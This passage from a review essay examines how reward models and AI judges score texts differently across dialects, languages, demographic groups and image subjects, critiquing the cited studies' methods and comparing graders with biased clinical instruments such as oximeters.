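The finding about education is less certain than it looks. The models' rankings agreed strongly for income groups (0.91) and age groups (0.8), but much less for education (0.42) and hardly at all for citizenship (0.05). The method may also favor groups whose members are divided. Suppose a reward model barely distinguishes between two answers, so the formula gives 52% and 48%. A group that splits 50 to 50 then gets a match of 0.98, and a group that splits 80 to 20 gets 0.72, although the model has no real preference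 that either group could share. If people with less education split more evenly on these questions, this effect alone could put them near the top of the ranking.

The surveys also cover only people in the United States, so they cannot show whether the models' opinions were closer to those of Filipinos, who were among the largest groups of labelers for InstructGPT.

### African American Language

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench and used rules to translate the prompts and responses from mainstream English. They assumed that the better response was still better after translation.

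All 17 models were less accurate when the text was in African American Language than when it was in mainstream English. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, which means about 26 mistakes per 100 items instead of 22. The gap is small for a single item, but training uses many thousands of comparisons, and some of the new mistakes were serious. When a prompt asked for the code to unlock a partner's phone, one model favored a refusal in mainstream English but a reply that gave a code in African American Language.

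The models also generally gave lower scores to responses translated into African American Language. Even when the prompt was in the dialect, the mainstream reply scored 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. This effect is much larger than the loss of accuracy, and a chatbot trained with these models could learn to avoid the dialect.

It is less clear that the dialect itself causes the lower scores. The translation rules respell words to reflect pronunciation, changing "upload" to "uploat" in one example, and a reward model might mark down any text with unusual spellings. Speakers of the dialect who checked the respelling rules gave them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models gave significantly higher scores to African American Language, six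 to mainstream English, and two to neither. This test is also limited, because the texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models rarely see in training. A fairer comparison would need prompts and responses written by speakers of the dialect, and a control set of mainstream text with just as many unusual spellings.

Users may not want replies in their own dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A loss of accuracy is an error whatever users prefer, because a refusal to reveal someone's code should get the higher score in every dialect. But the dialect of the reply is a matter of taste, and nobody in the experiment asked the speakers which dialect they preferred.

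### Differences between groups of texts

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses real-world data to compare reward models across nine traits, including age, gender and ethnicity. It measures how often a model agrees with members of each group and how it scores responses associated with each group, and it reports significant discrepancies. Agreement is the more direct test of validity because it uses a group's own judgments as the criterion. The paper also proposes a fix, as does *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which trains reward models under fairness constraints.

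Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models score the abstracts of research papers from eight fields, treating the fields as social groups, such as physicists and economists. Average scores differed significantly between most pairs of fields for every model, but with 2,000 abstracts per field, even a trivial difference could be statistically significant. By an estimate from their figures, the field explains about 3% of the variation in scores for ArmoRM, the model with the smallest differences, and about 18% for the model with the largest. The differences are therefore more than trivial for most of the models.

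Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but their data don't support this. They divide the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. If two fields average 10 and 11, the gap is 9.5% of the overall average. Subtracting 10 from every score keeps the rankings the same but raises the gap to 200%. The share of variation explained by field doesn't change when a constant is subtracted. By that measure, NVIDIA's Nemotron, which ranked first of the eight models on RewardBench, had the second-largest differences, at about 16%.

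It is also doubtful that these differences are unfair, because the study assumes that abstracts are equally good in every field. Even if they are, a constant gap in scores between fields, like one between dialects, would bias decisions based on a single cut-off but would not change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models for stereotypes about the people a text describes, not for how well the models serve their users. Each item in one of their datasets gives a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how often a 2024 Skywork model, one of the two most-downloaded models, scored the stereotypical continuation higher. The percentages are converted from the odds reported in the paper.

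| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | 51% |

The total of 51% looks neutral only because the model favors stereotypes about gender and profession and disfavors those about race and religion. The figure for religion could be due to chance because there were few pairs, but the other three are too far from 50% for chance to explain them. Favoring gender stereotypes is common, with 12 of 16 dedicated reward models doing so significantly and none significantly favoring the opposites.

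Choosing a model with a better RewardBench score would help with only some of these biases. Across 24 models, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance, and for all types together it was a negligible 0.14. Scores correlated much more strongly with recognizing safe and moral answers (0.80). Even the correlations for race and religion may have little to do with the benchmark itself, because they came mostly from differences between families of base models and disappeared within families. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base models.

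Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. A second dataset contains pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a person is "he" or "she". ArmoRM, the other most-downloaded model, treated the two versions almost identically, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but this fell to about 61% when they added an instruction to complete the text. A developer who ran only one of these tests, with one wording, could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model's bias.

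Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but fitting one in 56% of pairs. If a developer used it for best-of-N sampling, it might pick an irrelevant reply over a relevant one that contains a stereotype. The result again depended on the wording of the test. With an instruction to continue the text, the same model favored the fitting sentence about 87% of the time.

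### Telling the reward model what the reader wants

When groups want different answers, a developer can try giving the reward model information about the reader. Yang tried this with the older models in three ways: adding a short self-description, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, and adding a survey question with the reader's answer. None reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most of the models matched those opinions better without the added information.

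Zhou and Li tested newer models, using prompts that described the desired answer instead of the reader's identity. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt about armed robbery requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model has to give the highest score to the response that matches the prompt.

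A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was the most accurate of the 24 setups at comparing two responses, choosing correctly 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). It picked the best of four responses 49% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and no other setup did noticeably better. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order across all three wordings in only 58% of cases.

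So a current reward model does respond to stated wishes, but far from reliably. The size of the shortfall is hard to judge because the study has no human score for comparison. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the researchers checked a 20% sample by hand. In some cases a human reader might also find two of the four responses suitable. The test also doesn't cover people who leave their wishes unstated, as most probably do when they ask a chatbot a question.

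### Image reward models

Developers also train reward models to score pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used ones and found some of the largest effects in this literature. The groups in this study are the people shown in the pictures, not the people who use the software.

An image generator turns random noise into a picture that fits a prompt. Researchers found noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. A program then adjusted the noise step by step to raise a reward model's score. This turned 89% of the pictures of people who were not white into pictures of white people with a reward model called HPS, and 76% with another called ImageReward. White people nearly always stayed white. A third reward model, PickScore, tended to remove people's clothes, and raised the share of pictures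 with sexual content by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

These figures come from maximizing a score, and picking the best of a few pictures should have a weaker effect. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the researchers classified race with CLIP, an image-text model that was itself one of the reward models under test. But a simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. When Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest. This ranking held even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so the scores do not simply reflect a link between white people and praise.

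The bias probably has more than one source. CLIP did not learn from human preference votes, yet using it as the reward model still turned 36% of non-white people into white people. HPS, a version of CLIP trained further on human rankings of pictures, did so more than twice as often. This suggests that the rankings, or the pictures being ranked, strengthened an existing bias.

The instructions developers give labelers may matter as much as who the labelers are. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models trained on human votes tend to give attractive faces higher scores, as individual raters do. ImageReward was less affected than the others. The paper suggests this may be because its instructions to labelers put the least emphasis on personal taste.

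## How AI judges perform across languages, dialects and groups

An AI judge has no labelers of its own, so its reference population is everyone who shaped the training of the language model behind it. Nobody can list those people, but researchers can ask members of different groups to rate the same texts as the judge and see which group's ratings are closest to the judge's.

### The default rater

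*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) made this comparison for 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, each on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from existing data, where 971 people gave 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts and stated their gender, age, race and education. Twelve models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests, as chatbots are. The other eleven were base models, trained only to continue a text.

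A model gives each of the five ratings a probability, and Occhipinti and colleagues compared these probabilities with the spread of ratings in each group. Comparing only averages would have hidden differences in that spread. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated an angry comment about politicians. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one the highest. Both groups average 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the women's ratings are much more spread out.

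The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel. On a five-point scale the largest possible distance is 4, so the match between a judge and a group is:

match = 1 − distance / 4

For the angry comment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put most of its probability on the third and fourth ratings. This distribution was closer to the men's ratings (a distance of 0.97, which gives a match of 0.76) than to the women's (a distance of 1.45 and a match of 0.64).

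Across all the texts, every base model and most instruction-tuned ones matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is like moving 19% of the probability by one step. The models also matched college-educated raters best, and the gap between men and women was below 0.01.

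Part of the racial gap comes from how many raters each group had. Suppose a judge splits its probability evenly between two neighboring ratings, and opinion in two groups is split the same way. A group with one rater on each side gets a match of 1, while a group with a single rater gets 0.875, whichever side that person is on. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the gap for base models disappeared. The gap shrank for instruction-tuned models, but all of them still matched White raters better than Black raters. It is therefore fairly certain that instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, match White raters better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

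The result for education is weaker. All twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, but nine of them were closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness. Yang's older reward models also tended to match less educated Americans best, so models probably don't favor the same education level by default.

### Telling the judge whose view to take

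If a judge has a hidden default, a developer might try to replace it by naming another group in the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line stating the rater's race, age, gender or education, or two of these at once. This moved base models' ratings slightly closer to those of every group. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. When told to answer as a member of a group, these models moved closer to White people and men but further from women, Asian people and, most of all, Black people. On offensiveness, the match with Black raters fell by 0.074 and with Black women by 0.087.

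The next table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings from 0 to 1. A faithful judge would have the same number in both columns.

| Group | Difference between the group and all raters | Shift when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the judges raised their ratings when told to answer as a woman. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the judges also raised their ratings when told to answer as a Black person, but by about one and a half times as much as they should have. Since this made the judges' ratings match Black raters' less closely, they were probably already high enough before the prompt mentioned race. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that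 the demographic profile in the prompt triggers a stereotype of the group.

No minority group fared worse on politeness, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the judges rated the emails much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58). Anything that raised the judges' ratings therefore brought them closer to everyone's. The Asian profile also raised them, although Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did.

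Larger models matched people better overall but did not respond to the profiles any better. Occhipinti and colleagues also tried writing the prompt as an interview in which the rater states their own background. In this format, adding the profiles worsened instruction-tuned models' average match with each of the sixteen groups but still moved base models closer to every group. Yang also had little success steering reward models with self-descriptions. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but until someone shows that they do, developers who want to know what Black readers find offensive need to ask them directly.

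### The same answer in another language

A faithful translation of an answer should get the same grade as the original. Fu and Liu tested this in 2025 with five judges and parallel texts in 25 languages. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), agreement between languages in that test averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lower for languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it.

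Kappa can be as low as 0.3 even when most verdicts agree. Suppose a judge passes 95% of answers in each of two languages, and failures in one language are statistically independent of failures in the other. The two sets of verdicts then agree 90.5% of the time, but kappa is 0. Mehrabi and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where most scores were near the top of the scale.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judges on 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows the instruction better. The judges saw each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Switching from English changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, was right 77.9% of the time in English and 71.7% in Chinese. Since 14.1% of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, about 10% must have gone from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

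These judges are also unstable in English. Swapping the order of the two English responses changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's, only slightly fewer than switching to Chinese did. But random instability would not favor one language, and all four judges were most accurate in English. A language model translated the items and may have corrected or added some errors, but excluding the 19 items where this seemed most likely hardly changed the result.

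It is less clear whether judges prefer English itself. When Yin showed them an answer beside its own Chinese translation, they called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English using exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one written in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was the English one, even though the prompt told them to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, almost always leaned toward English answers, while M-Prometheus, built for multilingual judging, almost always leaned toward answers in the other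 language.

The two results are compatible. Yin's judges compared answers with the same content and could call a tie, whereas Zhou and colleagues required judges to choose, on questions they might not be able to answer. A judge that can't tell which answer is right has to choose on some other basis, such as language.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models did little better than guessing. The gap was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and economics. A judge may fail these items because it lacks the relevant knowledge or processes the language poorly. Either way, a Yoruba speaker's correct answer gets rejected, but the cause matters to developers because a better prompt can't supply missing knowledge.

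Judges may prefer some languages over others because they favor text that is more predictable to them. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is usually lower for English than for Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues found that answers with lower perplexity got more favorable verdicts, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. In their detailed example, M-Prometheus favored an English answer more when the competing answer was in Chinese than when both were in English, even at equal differences in perplexity. Language itself added the most explanatory power for rarer languages such as Yoruba. However, perplexity also depends on phrasing, which makes it hard to measure cleanly and may make the role of language look larger than it is.

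Translating a judge's instructions into the language of the answers doesn't reliably help. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with little training text. Most of the answers were human-written references, so the scores should have been high in every language. Switching the instructions from English to the language of the answer raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale but lowered Aya's by 0.32, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. The average change across the four judges was only 0.05, which would look like no effect.

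Higher scores are not necessarily better, and Gemma's scores with English instructions had been unusually low, so Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with people's ratings of translations in African languages. With translated instructions, Gemma's correlation with people's ratings was its highest (0.46) and Aya's was its lowest (0.22). Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may explain part of the weaker results, but all four judges received the same prompts.

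### Writers who use English as a second language

A writer's background can affect a grade even when everyone writes in the same language. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker, and tried to keep the content the same. Two open models graded the answers from 1 to 10 and were told to ignore grammar and style.

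Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen, and informal language lowered them by 1.90 and 1.20 points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, a drop of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics, and that could be chance. The judges gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, which left little room for differences to show. The content of an essay is also harder to keep constant, because an argument in slang may be less precise, but the drops in essay scores are hard to explain by content alone.

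Reviews of scientific papers gave a different result. For *Style Over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had a language model rewrite 504 conference papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers. Both versions were grammatical, but the non-native one had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences. Six AI reviewers scored the two versions almost identically, and none showed a significant preference. The test could have detected a preference, because the reviewers clearly favored the native versions when the prompt told them to give weight to style. The most likely reason for the difference is that Jadhav and colleagues' essays contained mistakes, such as missing articles, and phrases translated word for word.

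Confident wording had a much larger effect. All six reviewers scored papers higher when they were rewritten to sound certain than when they were rewritten to sound cautious. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% it would have accepted only the cautious one. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so ordinary differences between authors should matter less. But if researchers from some countries or disciplines learn to hedge more, this preference would lower their scores, even though a test of "native" and "non-native" English found no effect.

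The largest set of real essays comes from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a Gemma model to score 12,100 of them, 1,100 from each of eleven first languages. The model had been trained on 480 human-scored essays, so it falls between a prompted judge and a reward model. Trained raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored writers with European first languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It placed 52% of the European-language group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language group's.

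The training essays don't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of them, yet the model scored Koreans below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. However, the bands are wide, and about 43% of the European group's essays were in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's, so a European essay in the medium band is more likely to be near the top of it. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, this would produce about 0.1 points of the 0.33-point gap that Gayed found in the medium band. Random errors in the human ratings would explain a little more. Some of the gap, perhaps only half or two thirds, is therefore probably a real offset in the sense of the earlier equation.

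### Severity that changes with the essays

A judge's offset from human scores on one set of texts may be wrong for another set. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them score 1,400 essays that American students wrote for four English writing tasks. The table shows how far five of the judges departed from the human scores, as a percentage of the scale. Negative numbers mean the judge was harsher.

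| Judge | Brazilian essays | English essays, average | English tasks, mildest to harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | −4.3 to −27.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | −4.4 to −27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 | −13.4 to −35.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | −24.5 to −42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | −6.4 to −27.9 |

Llama was the only judge more lenient than people on the Brazilian Portuguese essays, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest. On the English essays, Llama was slightly harsher than Claude. For comparison, the two trained people who scored each English task differed by about 1% of the scale on average.

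These results don't show that judges are harsher in English, because the collections also differ in their writers, rubrics and human graders. The Brazilian scores came from essay-correction websites that give little information about who did the grading. Llama's severity varied by 23 points among the four English tasks alone, slightly more than the difference between the two collections. A developer who corrects a judge's severity statistically can therefore rely on the correction only for texts like those used to estimate it.

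Correlations with human scores, which many developers use to choose a judge, would not have exposed any of this. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest scored 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, on a scale of 1,000. Updating a model can also change its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions between two years would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well.

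### When judges agree with each other

Developers sometimes use several AI judges and treat agreement among them as a sign that their verdicts are sound. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated the same 1,182 answers. The table shows the average correlation between two AI judges, between two people, and between an AI judge and a person.

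| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the requirements of the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The judges agreed with each other about acceptable language as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much. They must therefore share a standard that people don't. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and similar training methods give the judges the same blind spots.

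Adding more judges removes only the errors that they don't share. If the correlations in the table's first row held for every pair, the average score of n judges would correlate with one person's ratings at:

0.21 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.36))

Five judges would reach 0.30, and adding more could not raise the figure above 0.35, which is about how well one person's rating predicts another's. When rating whether an answer meets the task's requirements, which a rater can check against a list, five judges would reach 0.53 and predict a person's rating better than another person does.

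Mukherjee and colleagues class invented content as subjective. This is debatable, because whether a claim is made up is mostly a question of fact. The human raters may have agreed so little with each other because they couldn't easily check the claims. If so, their ratings are a poor criterion for the AI judges, and the judges' low agreement with them is partly due to unreliable ratings.

Judges match people well in some other tasks. On one of Sunkavalli's English tasks, the best judge correlated with one of two trained raters at 0.69, while the raters correlated with each other at 0.62. On the unaltered conference papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.88 against 0.84). But it also had the strongest preference for confident wording of any reviewer, so good agreement on ordinary papers doesn't rule out a large bias.

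### Copied bias and added bias

An AI judge may have learned a bias from people, or it may have one that people lack. To tell which, researchers need people and judges to rate the same texts, with the content held constant. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) did this with emails by learners of Japanese and versions of the same emails that native speakers had rewritten. Six models and 1,536 native speakers rated the writers on five-point scales, based only on the emails.

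People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, which is not necessarily bias, since the learners' Japanese was less fluent. But they also rated the learners 0.57 points lower for qualities such as intelligence and competence, and 0.49 lower for warmth and trustworthiness, although the native versions made the same requests and excuses. All six models rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.62 for intelligence and competence, almost the same as people's, but only about 0.22 for warmth and trustworthiness. The simplest explanation is that the models learned these attitudes from text that people wrote, though they might have arrived at a similar gap in another way.

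Orita and colleagues found that the models' ratings of emails depended on whether the learner's first language was English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish, while people's ratings showed no significant differences between these groups. This looks like bias added by the models, though people's ratings vary a good deal from one rater to the next, which makes small differences hard to detect. One of the human comparisons also came close to significance, and the models may have responded to real differences in the emails.

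The clearest case of added bias is the shift in offensiveness ratings when a prompt tells a judge to answer as a woman, because the women in the data rated no differently from other raters. The lower accuracy in Yoruba is also the judge's own error, since an answer key shows which verdicts were wrong. It is not yet known whether judges also add the bias related to confident wording, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not ask people to review the rewritten papers. They cite earlier work suggesting that human reviewers mark down abstracts in non-native English, a bias their AI reviewers largely lacked.

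There is similar evidence of bias against dialects. A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues found that language models made racially biased decisions about people based on whether they wrote in African American English, even though the models had not been told the writers' race. Orita and colleagues modeled their approach partly on this study.

Copied bias is the harder kind to find because it makes a judge look better. If a judge reproduced the native speakers' ratings of the learners exactly, prejudice included, a developer who used those ratings as the criterion would see no fault. The health care score looked unbiased in the same way when it was checked against cost. The paired emails expose the problem because the native speakers had changed only the wording, so the learners' lower ratings for intelligence could not have come from the content.

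## Does the comparison with clinical instruments hold?

An oximeter that reads too high on dark skin resembles a judge that rejects correct answers in Yoruba, but a resemblance proves little. The argument from medicine to graders (reward models and AI judges) has five steps:

1. Graders work as instruments.
2. Their reference populations are narrow.
3. Their errors differ between user groups.
4. Those errors are hard to see in ordinary use.
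5. Therefore, developers should validate graders by group before using them.

The history of clinical instruments shows that faults of this kind can last for decades, but the evidence for each premise has to come from the graders themselves. The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated premise that the harm from the errors outweighs the expense of the tests that would find them.

### Preference has no blood sample

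A laboratory can check an oximeter's reading by measuring blood oxygen directly, but there is no equivalent measurement of how good a condolence letter is. A critic might argue that if a letter has no true score, a reward model cannot score it wrongly, and calling the model an instrument is only a metaphor.

But lung function norms have no true value to check against either, and psychologists routinely measure traits that nobody can observe. Sühr and colleagues describe how the makers of a personality test write questions for a defined population, give them to a sample and estimate how strongly each answer reflects the trait. The scores are valid for that population but may not be valid for others. For the same reason, the SAT, an American university entrance test built for older adolescents, is unsuitable for young children. Sühr and colleagues mainly criticize giving human tests to language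 models, which they compare to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. They also note that fairness research already treats models as instruments and people as the subjects.

The first premise stands, but the objection narrows the comparison. Only a grader's factual errors, such as approving a wrong drug dose, resemble an oximeter's errors. Its judgments of tone are closer to lung-function norms, where people had to choose a standard.

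### No single default group

In medicine, the hidden default was usually the same kind of person, often white, but studies of AI graders differ on which people the graders match best. Yang found that older reward models best matched less educated people and people from the American South, while the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested best matched college graduates. On offensive language, one study found language models closest to White and female raters, a second used the same data and found no such closeness to women, and a third found models closest to Asian Americans. Perhaps graders have no default, and each study's result reflects peculiarities of its data.

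In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) applied one method to five datasets with about 220,000 ratings. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed more with White raters than with Black raters in all five, at least when the researchers averaged each group's ratings. No other difference between groups appeared in all five datasets. Gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model gave the same label as an individual rater (0.015 on a measure of fit where 0 means no explanation). The figure rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how hard the text was to rate, how strict the rater was and how far the rater departed from their group's average. A model can therefore seem to agree less with a group partly because the group's members happened to rate harder texts.

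These conflicting results are good evidence that graders don't all share one default, except in the gap between White and Black raters. But the second premise requires only that each grader's reference population leave people out, and even NVIDIA's labelers, who came from 77 countries, compared no answers in Swahili. It is fair to call such a group "unrepresentative", though "narrow" is too strong. Because the results conflict, a developer also can't use them to predict which groups a new grader will suit. In Yang's study, reward models' match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

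The comparison is weaker for errors that add up across graders. Errors from clinical instruments added up because the same patients differed from the default population for one instrument after another. If graders have different defaults, one may disadvantage a person whom another favors.

### One grader prompted for many groups

The third premise has direct support, since reward models lose accuracy on African American Language and AI judges lose accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba. But unlike an oximeter, an AI judge can follow instructions, so a developer might tell it who the reader is.

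Giving AI judges an instruction that names a demographic group has worked badly so far. Occhipinti and colleagues found that only 5 of 11 profiles shifted the judges' politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed from other raters. For offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the more their agreement with the group's ratings fell (a correlation of −0.93).

Such a prompt resembles the race multiplier in the kidney equation, which applied the same adjustment to everyone in a category. Kidney specialists had more success by adding a second blood test. The equivalent for a judge would be information about the individual reader, and Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgments better than demographic labels did. The objection may therefore eventually hold for matters of taste, but it fails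 for knowledge, because a judge that doesn't know Yoruba can't learn it from a description of the reader.

### Replaced in months, retested in minutes

The bone age atlas has been in use for more than seventy years, while a grader may last one year. Graders are also far easier to retest. EXAKT needed 903 patients and two years to test five oximeter models. A developer who has stored a set of answers with a group's ratings can test the next grader on them in an afternoon. On this view, a grader's errors should be easy to see and should disappear quickly.

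Reward models and AI judges are cheaper to test than most clinical instruments were, but a cheap test helps only if somebody runs it. Hospitals held the readings that exposed the oximeter's bias for years before anybody compared them. Users are also less able than patients to notice a fault. A patient at least sees the "94" on the oximeter's display, whereas a chatbot's user sees neither the score nor the answers that the grader rejected.

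A new grader may also inherit an older model's errors, because developers often train it on that model's labels. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a test in which language models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. In early 2024, its makers had GPT-4 extract the facts from each note, then used a program to compute the "correct" score. Ye and colleagues recomputed the scores, had physicians review disputed cases, and flagged over a quarter of the test items as probably wrong. Some answers were based on misread notes or faulty formulas, and some questions could not be answered from the notes.

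Ye and colleagues then trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with either the original or the corrected answers as its reward. The corrected answers raised its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, measured against labels that followed the physicians' view. This shows that an old model's mistakes can reach a new one through its rewards, though the study did not examine differences between patient groups.

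How long an inherited bias lasts depends on who supplies the labels. Suppose an old grader prefers one style 55 to 45 and labels half of its successor's data, while people with no such preference label the rest. The successor prefers the style 52.5 to 47.5, and if the pattern repeats, the grader after that prefers it about 51 to 49. If the old grader supplies all the labels, the preference doesn't fade. If developers record only which answer scored higher, as many do, it can even grow. When two answers are otherwise equal, the old grader picks the same style every time, and its successor learns a preference of 100 to 0.

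A bias can also survive in the base model. Christian and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned toward "freedom" and Gemma toward "love" as the greatest thing ever, and the gap generally grew with size. So a developer who moves to a larger model in the same family may keep the old leanings. Other errors change abruptly, as when one update changed how severely Claude Sonnet judged essays. A developer can't rely on the previous version's test results in either case.

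Many systems may also share a grader, or use several graders with the same faults. Laboratories disclose too little for anyone to know how common this is. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies training with rubrics, warns that the trained models inherit whatever biases their judges share. One of its methods discards the responses on which judges disagree most, which could remove cases where a single judge correctly spots a safety problem. If only one of three judges read Yoruba well, this filter could discard the responses that judge graded correctly and the other two got wrong.

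The fourth premise therefore holds for a different reason than in medicine. Anyone who has a group's judgments to compare with a grader's can find the grader's errors fairly easily, but few developers have collected such judgments.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A biased grader is riskier than a biased clinical instrument because training changes a language model to suit its grader, whereas a patient's blood doesn't change to suit the oximeter.

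In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers look for the model that maximizes:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

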